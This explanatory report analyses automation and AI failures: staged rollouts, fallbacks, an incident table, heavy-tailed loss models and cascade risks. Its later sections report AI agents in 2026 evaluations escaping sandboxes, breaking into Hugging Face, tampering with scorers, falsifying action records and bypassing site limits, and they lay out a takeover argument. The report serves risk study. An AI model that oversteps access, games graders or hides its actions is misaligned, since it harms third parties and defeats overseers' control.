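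Staging also works only if the fault appears during the wait between stages. Nearly every machine that loaded CrowdStrike's update crashed immediately, so a small first group would have been enough to reveal the fault. Britain's flight plan software ran for years with its fault before it received the pair of codes that triggered it. Waymo could have introduced its confirmation rule one car at a time without finding out how it would work in a blackout that affected a third of a city.

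### Falling back on people

When automation stops, staff can do the work by hand if there are enough of them and they still know how. The controllers in 2023 kept every flight safe this way, but they lost most of their capacity to process new flight plans. Hospitals that lost access to their records in the CrowdStrike outage used paper.

Most of the expense of maintaining a fallback comes when nothing has failed. A hospital has to print forms, run drills and train new nurses in a procedure they may never need, and a robotaxi company has to pay people who can drive its cars away. Companies adopt automation partly to avoid such costs, so they tend to cut back the fallback as the automation proves reliable. Some of the work can also fall to other people. In San Francisco, first responders moved at least two Waymos themselves, and Carroll told the hearing that the city was becoming the company's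 default roadside assistance.

Fallback staff can become a shared weakness too. The remote assistance team helped cars every day when their software had low confidence. But all the cars relied on that one team, and this shared dependence caused them to stop together.

### Two suppliers instead of one

An organisation can also split its machines between two suppliers. Suppose each supplier's machines have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all failing on a given day. With one supplier, everything stops about once in three years. With two independent suppliers, everything stops about once in 2,700 years, but half the machines stop about once in 16 months. The average number of machine failures is the same. Splitting therefore helps a hospital that can run on half its computers, but harms a business that needs all of them.

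A customer that uses two suppliers has to pay for two contracts and for staff who understand both systems, and attackers have two products to search for weaknesses. The suppliers may not be independent. Two booking systems from different companies can both run in data centers in Northern Virginia, and a customer can't easily find out whether they do.

Even separately written programs can share mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile defence problem, which students at two universities had written from the same specification without working together. Most versions were extremely reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of a million test cases, far more than expected if the versions failed independently. Some of the inputs were difficult, and different students wrote programs that handled them incorrectly.

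## How severe the worst cases are

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, more than twice as many as the other eleven cases in the table below combined. The table covers twelve of the best-documented failures. "Time to detection" is the time from the first harm until someone able to act knew which system was failing. Where that moment is unclear, it is the time from the first harm until the first official finding or remedy.

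| Case | Sector | Label | Deaths | People affected | Money lost | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Health | Fixed-rule automation | 3 | 6 overdosed | Unknown | 11 months |
| Horizon, from 1999 | Finance | Ordinary software | Possibly 13 | About 10,000 | £1.44 billion in redress | About 20 years |
| US–Canada blackout, 2003 | Energy | Ordinary software and fixed-rule automation | About 90 | 50 million | $4–10 billion | Over an hour |
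| Knight Capital, 2012 | Finance | Fixed-rule automation | 0 | Shareholders and other traders | Over $460 million | Under 45 minutes |
| Uber crash in Tempe, 2018 | Transport | Learned model and fixed-rule automation | 1 | 1 | Undisclosed | About a day |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2018–23 | Transport | Learned model | Up to 29 | People in 956 crashes | Unknown | Nearly 6 years |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Transport | Fixed-rule automation | 346 | 346 | About $19 billion | 9 days |
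| Epic's first sepsis model, from 2018 | Health | Learned model | Unknown | About 1,700 missed cases at one hospital | Unknown | About 3 years |
| Zillow, 2021 | Finance | Probably learned model | 0 | About 2,000 jobs cut | $304 million | Months |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Several | Ordinary software | None known | Users of 8.5 million computers | $5.4 billion | Under 78 minutes |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Energy | Fixed-rule automation | At least 8 | Over 50 million | About €1.6 billion | Seconds |
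| Waymo in San Francisco, 2025 | Transport | Fixed-rule automation | None known | Road users around 829 cars | Unknown | Disputed |

The MAX figure is Boeing's own estimate from January 2020. The range for the 2003 blackout comes from the official task force and covers only the United States. The Iberian figure is an estimate by Spain's main employers' federation.

### Patterns and uncertain cells

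The deaths in the table add up to 490, and the cases labelled only as learned models account for 29 of them, or 6%. That small share is poor evidence that learned models are safer, because they have rarely controlled an airliner or a power grid. The share could also be higher if the table had a death count for Epic's sepsis model. If reliance on the model had caused the deaths of one in a hundred of the patients it missed, 17 people would have died at a single hospital, and hundreds of hospitals used it.

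The failures that took longest to detect hurt people one at a time, and each case had another plausible explanation. The Post Office could blame a missing sum on a dishonest subpostmaster, Tesla could blame a crash on a distracted driver, and doctors would expect some patients with sepsis to die. The loss of electricity in Spain, by contrast, was obvious without an inquiry.

Several of the death counts are not comparable. The 90 deaths from New York's 2003 blackout are an estimate of excess mortality, while the eight in Spain and Portugal come only from news reports, so the toll there could be much higher. One account of the Horizon scandal gives at least seven suicides instead of 13. The 29 Tesla deaths include people who died when another vehicle hit the Tesla.

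"None known" means that no deaths have been confirmed, though some may have occurred. Knight's trading error almost certainly killed nobody, but the effect of the CrowdStrike outage on hospital patients has not been established. The $5.4 billion figure for that outage covers only Fortune 500 companies. The Horizon figure is the amount claimants have received so far, so it is a better measure of the government's payments than of the victims' losses.

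### How the MIT tracker scores severity

The MIT tracker rates far more incidents, but most have little in common with these twelve. Around half involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Giudici and colleagues counted 567 of the 1,498 incidents in the 10 June 2026 export under malicious actors and only 314 (21%) under safety failures and limitations of AI systems.

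Most ratings are at the low end of the scale. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) are rated 1 and only 10 (0.7%) are rated 5. Even ten seems too many, since the original threshold for a 5 was a loss of $10 billion, nearly twice the estimated loss from the CrowdStrike outage. Some of the ten may be reports on the total cost of a type of fraud, since a single database entry can contain hundreds of separate harms, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Others may be scoring mistakes.

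Direct harm to infrastructure and the environment has the lowest ratings. This is partly because the database is unlikely to include incidents such as a blackout caused by relays.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative shows the distribution of each incident's highest rating, including the share at 4 or 5, in an interactive chart rather than as a fixed figure. That share is very sensitive to rare errors, because every incident has at least ten ratings and a single 4 or 5 is enough to include it. If the language model wrongly gave a 4 or 5 in 1% of its ratings, and these errors were independent, about 10% of harmless incidents would have at least one such rating (1 − 0.99^10).

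The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page has an older sample of 99 incidents graded by people, which allows a rough comparison. The annotators rated 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and could not grade the other 16. But "severe" on that scale meant a small number of deaths, which would be a 3 on the newer scale.

The newer scale has very wide bands at the top. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* adapted it for a survey, in a version where 1 to 99 deaths is a 3 and anything from there up to a million is a 4. If the tracker uses the same bands, its 4 for the 737 MAX was correct, and an accident that killed a thousand times as many people would also get a 4. The bands also explain why car crashes never score highly. Of the 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, 72 were negligible or minor, three were substantial and none was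 severe, although the set includes well-known fatal crashes.

The tracker's language model works from reports that may omit the number of victims or the size of the loss. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) acknowledges that such models sometimes invent details and tend to use only part of a rating scale. It also describes the test behind the claim that the model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other. Two reviewers independently graded ten incidents for ten kinds of harm each. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so matching it is a low standard. The score somewhat understates their agreement, because when most severity ratings are 1, chance agreement is high and a few differences lower the score a lot.

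Some models also classify incidents more consistently than others. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, repeating its classifications 94% of the time on average. The least consistent model did so 69% of the time. The researchers plan to regrade the whole database with a newer model and revised instructions. Any change in the share of severe incidents after that could come from the new model or instructions rather than from the incidents.

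### Heavy tails

Nearly three-quarters of the deaths in the table come from one case. Such lopsided totals are typical of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few extreme events account for much of the harm. The simplest example is the Pareto distribution. For any size x above a minimum m, the chance that an event X is larger than x is:

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Suppose every accident of some type kills at least 10 people. If α is 2, one accident in 100 kills more than 100 people and one in 10,000 kills more than 1,000. If α is 0.7, about one in 5 kills more than 100 and one in 25 kills more than 1,000.

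The formula also gives the typical size of the worst event in a record of n events. This is roughly the size that one event in n exceeds:

(x/m)^(−α) = 1/n, so x = m × n^(1/α)

With 100 accidents, the worst typically kills about 100 people if α is 2 and about 7,200 if α is 0.7. Doubling the number of accidents multiplies the typical death toll of the worst one by 2^(1/α), which is 1.4 if α is 2 and 2.7 if α is 0.7. When α is small, the worst accident so far is therefore a poor guide to the worst accident in a longer record.

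The average can also be infinite, which happens when α is 1 or less. Above 1, the average is αm/(α − 1), or 20 deaths when m is 10 and α is 2. When α is exactly 1, the chance of exceeding a given size halves each time the size doubles, so accidents that kill 10 to 20 people add as much to the average as those that kill 20 to 40, or 40 to 80, and so on without end. Below 1, each larger range adds more than the one before.

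No real accident can kill more people than exist, so the true average loss is always finite. But that average then depends mostly on the ceiling, meaning the largest possible loss. If α is 0.5, the average is the square root of the minimum loss times the ceiling. With a minimum of $20 million, the average is $2 billion if the ceiling is $200 billion, and $20 billion if the ceiling is $20 trillion. An analyst who has never seen a loss near either ceiling has little basis for choosing between them.

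### Fitting a tail to famous cases

The usual estimate of α is the number of events divided by the sum of ln(x/m) for those events. Six events in the table killed at least three people: the two MAX crashes counted separately (189 and 157), the blackouts (90 and 8), Horizon (13) and the Therac-25 (3). With m set at 3, these give an α of 0.43, which implies an infinite average. With m set at 90, only three events remain and α is 2.3, which implies that the average is finite and fairly stable. The data don't show which minimum is right.

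More cases would improve the estimate of the tail exponent only slowly. Even if twelve events came from a perfect Pareto distribution with a known minimum, an estimated exponent of 1 would have a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.6. Narrowing that interval to within 10% of the estimate would take nearly 400 events.

The cases in this table were chosen because they were large or unusually well investigated. Smaller ones are missing, which makes the tail look heavier, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not correct this. If the list had overlooked ten events with five deaths each, adding them would raise the first estimate from 0.43 to 0.84. The estimate also depends on what counts as one event. Horizon's deaths happened over many years, and counting them as separate events would change the result.

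### Tails in fields with better records

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, examined 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002, measured by customers affected. Their best fit used only the 59 or so blackouts that cut off more than about 230,000 customers, and gave an α of 1.3 ± 0.3. (They report it as 2.3 because they use a different form of the equation.) A Pareto tail was plausible, but a lognormal distribution, whose average is always finite, fitted about equally well. The data exclude the 2003 blackout, which cut off 50 million people.

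Nuclear accidents appear to have a heavier tail. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) gives cost estimates for 175 events, and Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 combined. For accidents after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the paper estimates α at 0.5 to 0.6. It also argues that the largest accidents are even more severe than this tail predicts, because a reactor that gets out of control can start a runaway process that doesn't occur in smaller accidents. This claim is hard to test because there have been so few accidents of that size.

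Their results changed considerably between drafts. In a 2015 version, they estimated a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, and in the published version they changed the period to 60 to 150 years. In the draft, they also calculated that Fukushima would need a rating of 11 on the nuclear industry's severity scale to match its cost. The scale stops at 7, so it has the same problem as the MIT tracker's top bands.

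Researchers disagree most about cyber losses, though many of their studies count stolen records rather than money. Maillart and Sornette (2010) estimated α at 0.7 for the number of personal records lost in a data breach. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, analysed more than 2,200 American breaches and found that a lognormal distribution fitted the breach sizes well. They also found no growth in the size or frequency of breaches over ten years, and attributed the apparent rise to a few extreme cases.

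Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) used a Pareto distribution with a ceiling and estimated the largest possible breach at about 200 million records. Yahoo later disclosed that attackers had obtained data on all three billion of its accounts in 2013, so a breach far above the ceiling had already happened during the period the study covered.

### *Dark Speculation*

Insurers sometimes have to price disasters that have never happened. As part of a US terrorism insurance programme, the government sent them a scenario in which a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time and the wind, and asked each company to estimate its losses. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing this routinely for advanced AI:

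1. One group writes a detailed scenario of a catastrophe, including who does what and at which points a different action would prevent it.
2. Underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, separately estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost.
3. A coordinating body combines these estimates with those for disasters that have happened, publishes the results and commissions another scenario.

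Each scenario raises the expected annual loss by its yearly frequency times its average loss. If underwriters expect a $40 billion disaster once in 200 years, that scenario adds $200 million a year. An analyst who uses only past events would leave out all of it. The model also allows for analysts who think of some disasters unaided. If they capture a quarter of this risk, their estimate is still $150 million a year too low.

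Having writers develop the scenarios and underwriters judge their likelihood is meant to control exaggeration. Writers have reason to make a scenario frightening, but underwriters who did not write it can judge it almost impossible. A detailed scenario can also expose a safeguard that nobody has tested. For example, a full account of a sensor failing on a 737 MAX would have included the alerts that Boeing's simulator tests left out.

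The conclusion that speculation improves estimates depends partly on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that an analyst who doesn't use scenarios can never estimate an imagined risk better than one who does. It also assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average zero, although there is no real disaster to check the estimates against. If one underwriter expects the $40 billion disaster once a century and another expects it once in 10,000 years, the first adds $400 million to expected annual losses and the second adds $4 million. More scenarios won't correct an error that all the underwriters share. Carpenter and colleagues do consider an anxious group whose inflated estimates lead a regulator to ban or delay AI without good reason.

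The mathematics also requires a finite average loss, which an uncapped Pareto distribution lacks when α is 1 or less. The model's formulas for uncertainty also require a finite variance, which means α must be above 2. None of the Pareto fits above for blackouts, nuclear accidents or data breaches meets this second condition. Underwriters can cap losses, but when α is small the answer depends largely on the cap they choose.

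In the model, disasters occur independently, and rounds of speculation do not influence each other. Carpenter and colleagues concede that real attacks may cluster after someone finds a new weakness, and that damage to a power grid can spread to markets. They add that a misaligned AI system might avoid the harmful actions people had prepared for and choose others, so some scenarios may need to stay secret.

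### Does any case count as an AI disaster?

The OECD defines an AI disaster as a serious AI incident that also disrupts a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The OECD describes an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A relay that compares a voltage with a fixed limit hardly fits that description.

| Case | AI system involved | Serious harm | Community or society disrupted |
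|---|---|---|---|
| US–Canada blackout | No | Yes | Yes |
| Iberian blackout | No | Yes | Yes |
| CrowdStrike | Not in the fault | Yes, financial | Partly |
| 737 MAX | No | Yes | No |
| Horizon | No | Yes | Partly |
| Waymo in San Francisco | Yes | None known | Yes, for an evening |
| Tesla Autopilot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Epic's sepsis model | Yes | Unproved | No |

No case meets all three conditions. The blackouts come closest in the harm they did. The MAX crashes killed more people, but cities and countries kept functioning. Horizon ruined thousands of lives and damaged some villages' trust in their postmasters, but the harm was spread over two decades.

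Among the cases that involved AI, the San Francisco stoppage came closest to disrupting a community, because the robotaxis obstructed emergency crews during a blackout. It counts as an AI case even though a fixed rule made the cars wait, because the OECD's test applies to the whole robotaxi, which is an AI system. If investigators showed that the 40-minute ambulance delay had killed a patient, the stoppage would become a serious incident. Whether it was a disaster would depend on how far it had strained the city's capacity to cope.

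The school shooting in Canada that families are suing OpenAI over could be a stronger candidate. A shooting can overwhelm a small community, and the OECD counts harm that the use of an AI system indirectly leads to. The families would still have to show that ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

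## What the record suggests about future disasters

No recorded failure clearly meets the OECD's definition of an AI disaster, but AI systems are becoming more capable and people are using them for more dangerous work. Forecasts of disasters therefore depend on how far one can extrapolate from past failures.

### From a list of failures to a forecast

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed 16 AI failures between 1959 and 2016, ten of them from the last two years, and described the trend as exponential. Their argument for much larger failures has four steps:

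1. Any AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it.
2. As AI becomes more capable, its failures will become more frequent and more serious.
3. A general AI could do everything that narrow systems do, so it could fail in all the ways they fail, and in new ones.
4. A single failure of a superintelligent system could leave no chance of recovery.

We can't predict whether an AI will hurt anyone just from the fact that every AI almost certainly fails eventually, since lifts and light switches do too.

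The list also can't show that failures grow with capability, because it has no measure of exposure. It includes both a false warning of nuclear attack and a program that lost a game of Go. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that, depending on the criteria, the list "could be grown almost infinitely".

Newer counts have the same weakness. Stanford University's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) treats the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check its safety. But the number of Americans using chatbots each week grew about sevenfold over roughly the same period, while incidents grew 2.4-fold. The rate of harm could easily have fallen, though this is uncertain because chatbots account for only some of the incidents. In California, incidents per mile for automated cars stayed flat or fell as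 the technology improved.

Society recovered from every failure on the list, so the claim about unrecoverable failure doesn't come from the list. If that claim is true, even a small risk matters, because a 0.1% chance each year comes to nearly 10% over a century. Judging whether failures could become that large requires knowing what would make them grow. The cases suggest four ways this could happen: small harms could add up, copies of a system could fail together, failures could spread between sectors, and capable agents could misuse their power.

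### Small harms that add up

Harm could reach the scale of a disaster without any single large event. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems get a small share of their decisions wrong.
2. Companies use them for so many decisions that a small share is a large number.
3. Most of the errors are too minor or too scattered for anyone to notice and correct.

Hospital risk scores fit all three premises, although no study has shown how many deaths they cause. Self-driving cars fit the first two, since even a national fleet far safer than human drivers could be involved in thousands of deaths a year.

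However, those deaths would replace a much larger number, and the argument leaves out the harm that AI systems prevent. Hospital units that used the CONCERN score had fewer deaths than units that didn't, even though the score must sometimes have been wrong. More large randomised trials of systems in ordinary use would count against this pattern if they had similar results.

Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that small harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In this "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse. Most writers on AI have instead imagined a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a very powerful system causes one abrupt, overwhelming event.

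Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and attackers use networks of household devices against power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For instance, a government that nobody trusts would struggle to organise a response to a blackout.

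The argument depends on how well societies recover between disruptions. Suppose a society can absorb 100 points of damage and each disruption does 10. If it repairs half of the outstanding damage before the next disruption, outstanding damage never exceeds 20 points. If it repairs only a twentieth, outstanding damage passes 100 points at the fourteenth disruption.

Most of the societies in this record recovered quickly. Share prices rebounded within minutes in 2010, and the Iberian blackout was over in about a day. Horizon is the main exception, since Britain is still compensating victims more than 25 years after the system was introduced. Some damage may also outlast the visible recovery, because lost trust is hard to measure. If countries went through a series of similar AI failures and recovered at least as fast each time, the accumulative hypothesis would look much weaker.

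### Copies that fail together

Simultaneous failure is the best-supported route to a future disaster in the incident record. A disaster of this kind requires many machines with the same fault, a trigger that reaches them at the same time, and too few people to take over the work. The CrowdStrike outage met all three conditions, as did the robotaxi stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan.

Yet none of those three events has a confirmed death. One reason is that the machines stopped, which is usually less dangerous than doing the wrong thing. A hundred taxis that stop in a road block traffic, but they could kill dozens of people if they accelerated through red lights instead. The 737 MAX did do the wrong thing, and every aircraft had the same design flaw, but the flaw took effect only when an aircraft's own sensor failed. The record contains no case in which a single trigger made a whole fleet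 do something lethal.

People can also die when a service they depend on stops, as the blackouts showed. The danger therefore grows as hospitals and utilities come to rely on a few AI models that they can't quickly replace.

Copies of a learned model might share fewer failures than copies of ordinary software do. Engineers could test this by giving many copies slightly different versions of the same emergency and checking whether they make the same mistake. Scattered errors would be evidence against the pattern of shared failures, as would a series of faulty updates that suppliers caught after sending them to a small first group.

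### Failures that spread between sectors

A failure in one sector can also cause failures in others. The argument that AI will make this worse runs as follows:

1. Power, transport, health care and finance already depend on each other.
2. AI adds connections, because companies in different sectors use the same models, data and cloud providers.
3. Automated systems can pass on an error before people have time to break the connection.

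In San Francisco, a failure in one sector spread to others. A substation fire cut power to traffic lights, which stalled robotaxis, which delayed an ambulance and fire crews. The CrowdStrike outage is a weaker example than it seems. It affected hospitals, airlines and banks on the same day mostly because they had installed the same update, rather than because one sector's failure caused another's.

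The chains in the record are short, which is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose each failed service brings down R others on average. If R is below 1, the expected number of failures, including the first, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

That comes to 2 services if R is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. At 1 or above, a chain can continue until no services are left to fail. A few extra connections could therefore matter much more in an economy where R is already close to 1 than in one where it is low.

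Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 3 December 2026) that the United States is adding such connections faster than it can make them safe. They point out that AI increasingly helps to run power, transport and communications, but also needs electricity, water and telecommunications to work. A blackout could therefore disable tools that operators need to restore power. AI is also expected to replace staff, which would leave fewer people able to step in.

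The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still have. It mainly recommends building in resilience now, before changes become too expensive. The comparison is good because in both cases each utility gains from the new connection while others share the risk. But the claim that AI is becoming essential to managing the grid goes further than the evidence, since utilities still mostly use learned models for forecasting and inspection.

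Advice from an AI model could still contribute to a blackout. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an attacker tampers with documents that a grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action, a tired operator accepts it, and other automated tools reuse the false information. The example shows how such a failure could happen but gives no evidence of how likely it is.

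Nobody has good figures for exposure either. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* reports that there is little information on where British infrastructure uses AI or how much operators depend on it. RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute are developing a way to monitor both, based mainly on evidence from the energy and water sectors.

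Outages at AI suppliers offer a natural test of this pattern. If a major model were unavailable for a day and the hospitals, banks and utilities that use it carried on with little trouble, R would probably be low. Several such outages with the same result, as dependence on AI grew, would be strong evidence against the pattern.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island prompted the American sociologist Charles Perrow to propose a general theory of failures in complicated systems in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought two properties made a system dangerous. The first is complex interactions, where parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, where one step follows another so quickly that there is little time or slack to stop a failure from spreading.

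Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear power stations. He meant that they are bound to happen eventually, even if they are rare and the staff are competent. Dams are tightly coupled but fairly simple, while universities are complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture can be held the following week.

His theory predicts that extra safeguards will sometimes cause accidents, because they add interactions. Amazon's extra copies of a program and Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights were both precautions, and each helped cause a breakdown.

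Other researchers replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They credited constant training, backup staff, attention to small errors, and letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. If this "high-reliability" theory is right, accident rates should fall with effort and differ widely between organisations that use the same technology. The 95% fall in the risk of fatal commercial accidents in the United States since 1997 fits the theory well.

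Both theories are hard to test. A supporter of Perrow can say that any safe system just hasn't had its accident yet, and the high-reliability researchers chose organisations that already had good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories using the history of US nuclear weapons and concluded that Perrow's fitted better. There had been no accidental nuclear detonation, which seemed to favour the high-reliability theory, but Sagan found a long series of near misses, some involving safety systems.

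Perrow's theory doesn't explain everything in this record. He distinguished accidents caused by unexpected interactions from the far more common ones that begin when one component fails and follow a foreseeable path. The 737 MAX crashes are closer to the second kind. Boeing could have prevented them with ordinary precautions, such as comparing readings from two sensors.

Designers can also change how tightly a system is coupled. Relying on one remote team couples the vehicles in a robotaxi fleet more tightly, while staged updates and manual fallbacks loosen the coupling.

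### Systems that make plans

All these arguments are extrapolations from machines that made no plans of their own. A capable AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, can look for a way around a safeguard, as MCAS did not do with the cutout switches.

An agent that wants to get past two safeguards can search for conditions in which both fail, and then use the same method again. This undermines the usual case for backups, which assumes that independent safeguards seldom fail together. Past accident rates don't measure how well a safeguard resists such an agent. Carpenter and colleagues call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

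The objection doesn't show that future harm will be worse. MCAS could not detect that the aircraft wasn't stalling, but a more capable system might have. The record of simpler machines could therefore overstate the danger of some failures while containing almost no evidence about others. Incidents involving AI agents in 2026 are more relevant.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its models. A security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* said about 200 of the tasks were impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, the agents got onto the internet, used an unauthorised message board to share ways to cheat, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models.

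OpenAI let Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack. Most often, they joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They had misunderstood the scorer and wrongly expected it to fail them for cheating.

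The agents also tried to hide their cheating by falsifying records of their actions, though they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased model, so the attack was partly a common-mode failure. It also spread like a cascade, because once one agent found a way in, hundreds of others used it within hours. The incident is labelled "learned model".

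The investigation covered little beyond that one week, although OpenAI says agents had used unauthorised boards since May. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators had too much material to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

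The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with public models, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and was still checking whether the agents had reached customers' data. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* adds that the agents gained permission to change a small number of source-code repositories, but that Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its released software. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later* says the agents also used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other public services. None of these sources mentions injuries or estimates the cost.

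### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

In October the company disclosed more cases, which it considered much less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past a limit in one of its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.

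The false murder tip to the Philadelphia police was among these cases. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic thought the model was inventing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. The police system marked the tip as spam, so detectives never received it. If they had, they might have wasted time or questioned an innocent person.

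The agent incidents, which are also labelled "learned model", together caused far less harm than Knight Capital's 45 minutes of bad trades. We can't tell from them whether agents are becoming more dangerous, because the companies have not published how many tasks their agents carried out. The incidents matter mainly because the agents worked around restrictions, which no relay or autopilot in the earlier cases did.

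### Could capable agents take over?

The argument that such behaviour could end in disaster goes like this:

1. Training rewards models for high scores, so capable models learn to get high scores in ways their makers did not intend.
2. Access, credentials and influence are useful for almost any goal, so agents will tend to acquire them.
3. Companies will give agents more access as they become more useful, while the agents get better at evading monitoring.
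4. Eventually, agents will hold power that people can't take back.

The Hugging Face incident supports the first two premises, since the agents acquired credentials while pursuing a better score. It partly supports the third, because they evaded OpenAI's controls for days. It doesn't support the fourth, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, revoked the credentials and shut the agents out.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he was concerned that training rewards high scores rather than real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, it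 felt more than halfway to a full takeover. She was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late. "Halfway" is an expert's impression rather than a measurement, since nobody knows how much harder the remaining steps are.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published before any of these events, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question takeover scenarios. They argue that these scenarios assume a system can gain great power without first proving reliable in less important work. They expect organisations to test AI in minor roles, limit its permissions and monitor it, as with other risky technology. Such controls can work even if the model has bad goals. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of failure.

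The break-in provides evidence for both sides. Ordinary security measures contained the damage, as the sceptics would expect. But the agents gained access to Hugging Face without permission during a test, before OpenAI had released the main model involved. Gradual deployment offers little protection if a model can cause serious harm while its makers are still testing it.

The disagreement is largely about whether controls will improve as fast as the agents do. Companies could provide evidence by publishing the number of unauthorised actions per million agent tasks. A steady fall in that rate as models became more capable would count against this pattern, provided that independent testers had planted violations and confirmed that the monitoring caught them. A fall only in tests that the models could recognise as tests would be much weaker evidence.

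### Do small disasters lead to lasting reform?

If small failures come first, people may learn enough from them to prevent a large one. In 1937, for example, an untested medicine killed about 100 Americans, and within a year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That requirement still exists, as do the price bands introduced after the 2010 flash crash. But these examples are a biased sample, because few people remember the small disasters that led to no reforms.

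Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley reduced this problem by studying US airlines over a fixed period, from 1990 to 2007, in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). Airlines became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, and after near misses where the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

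Safety improvements can also fade. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that drug companies paid more attention to safety after a serious error, then gradually returned to other priorities. Reports of automated-vehicle incidents have risen sharply after famous crashes and then fallen, for reasons that remain unclear.

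OpenAI's experience resembles the airlines' harmless-looking near misses. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, its agents had caused an outage in an internal system that they were using to exchange messages. Staff fixed the flaw, cleared the message board and resumed testing. The Indian Express's *How did OpenAI’s agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* reports that, by OpenAI's account, staff did not grasp the wider implications. The agents soon found another way to communicate. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake in handling an earlier, smaller trading loss.

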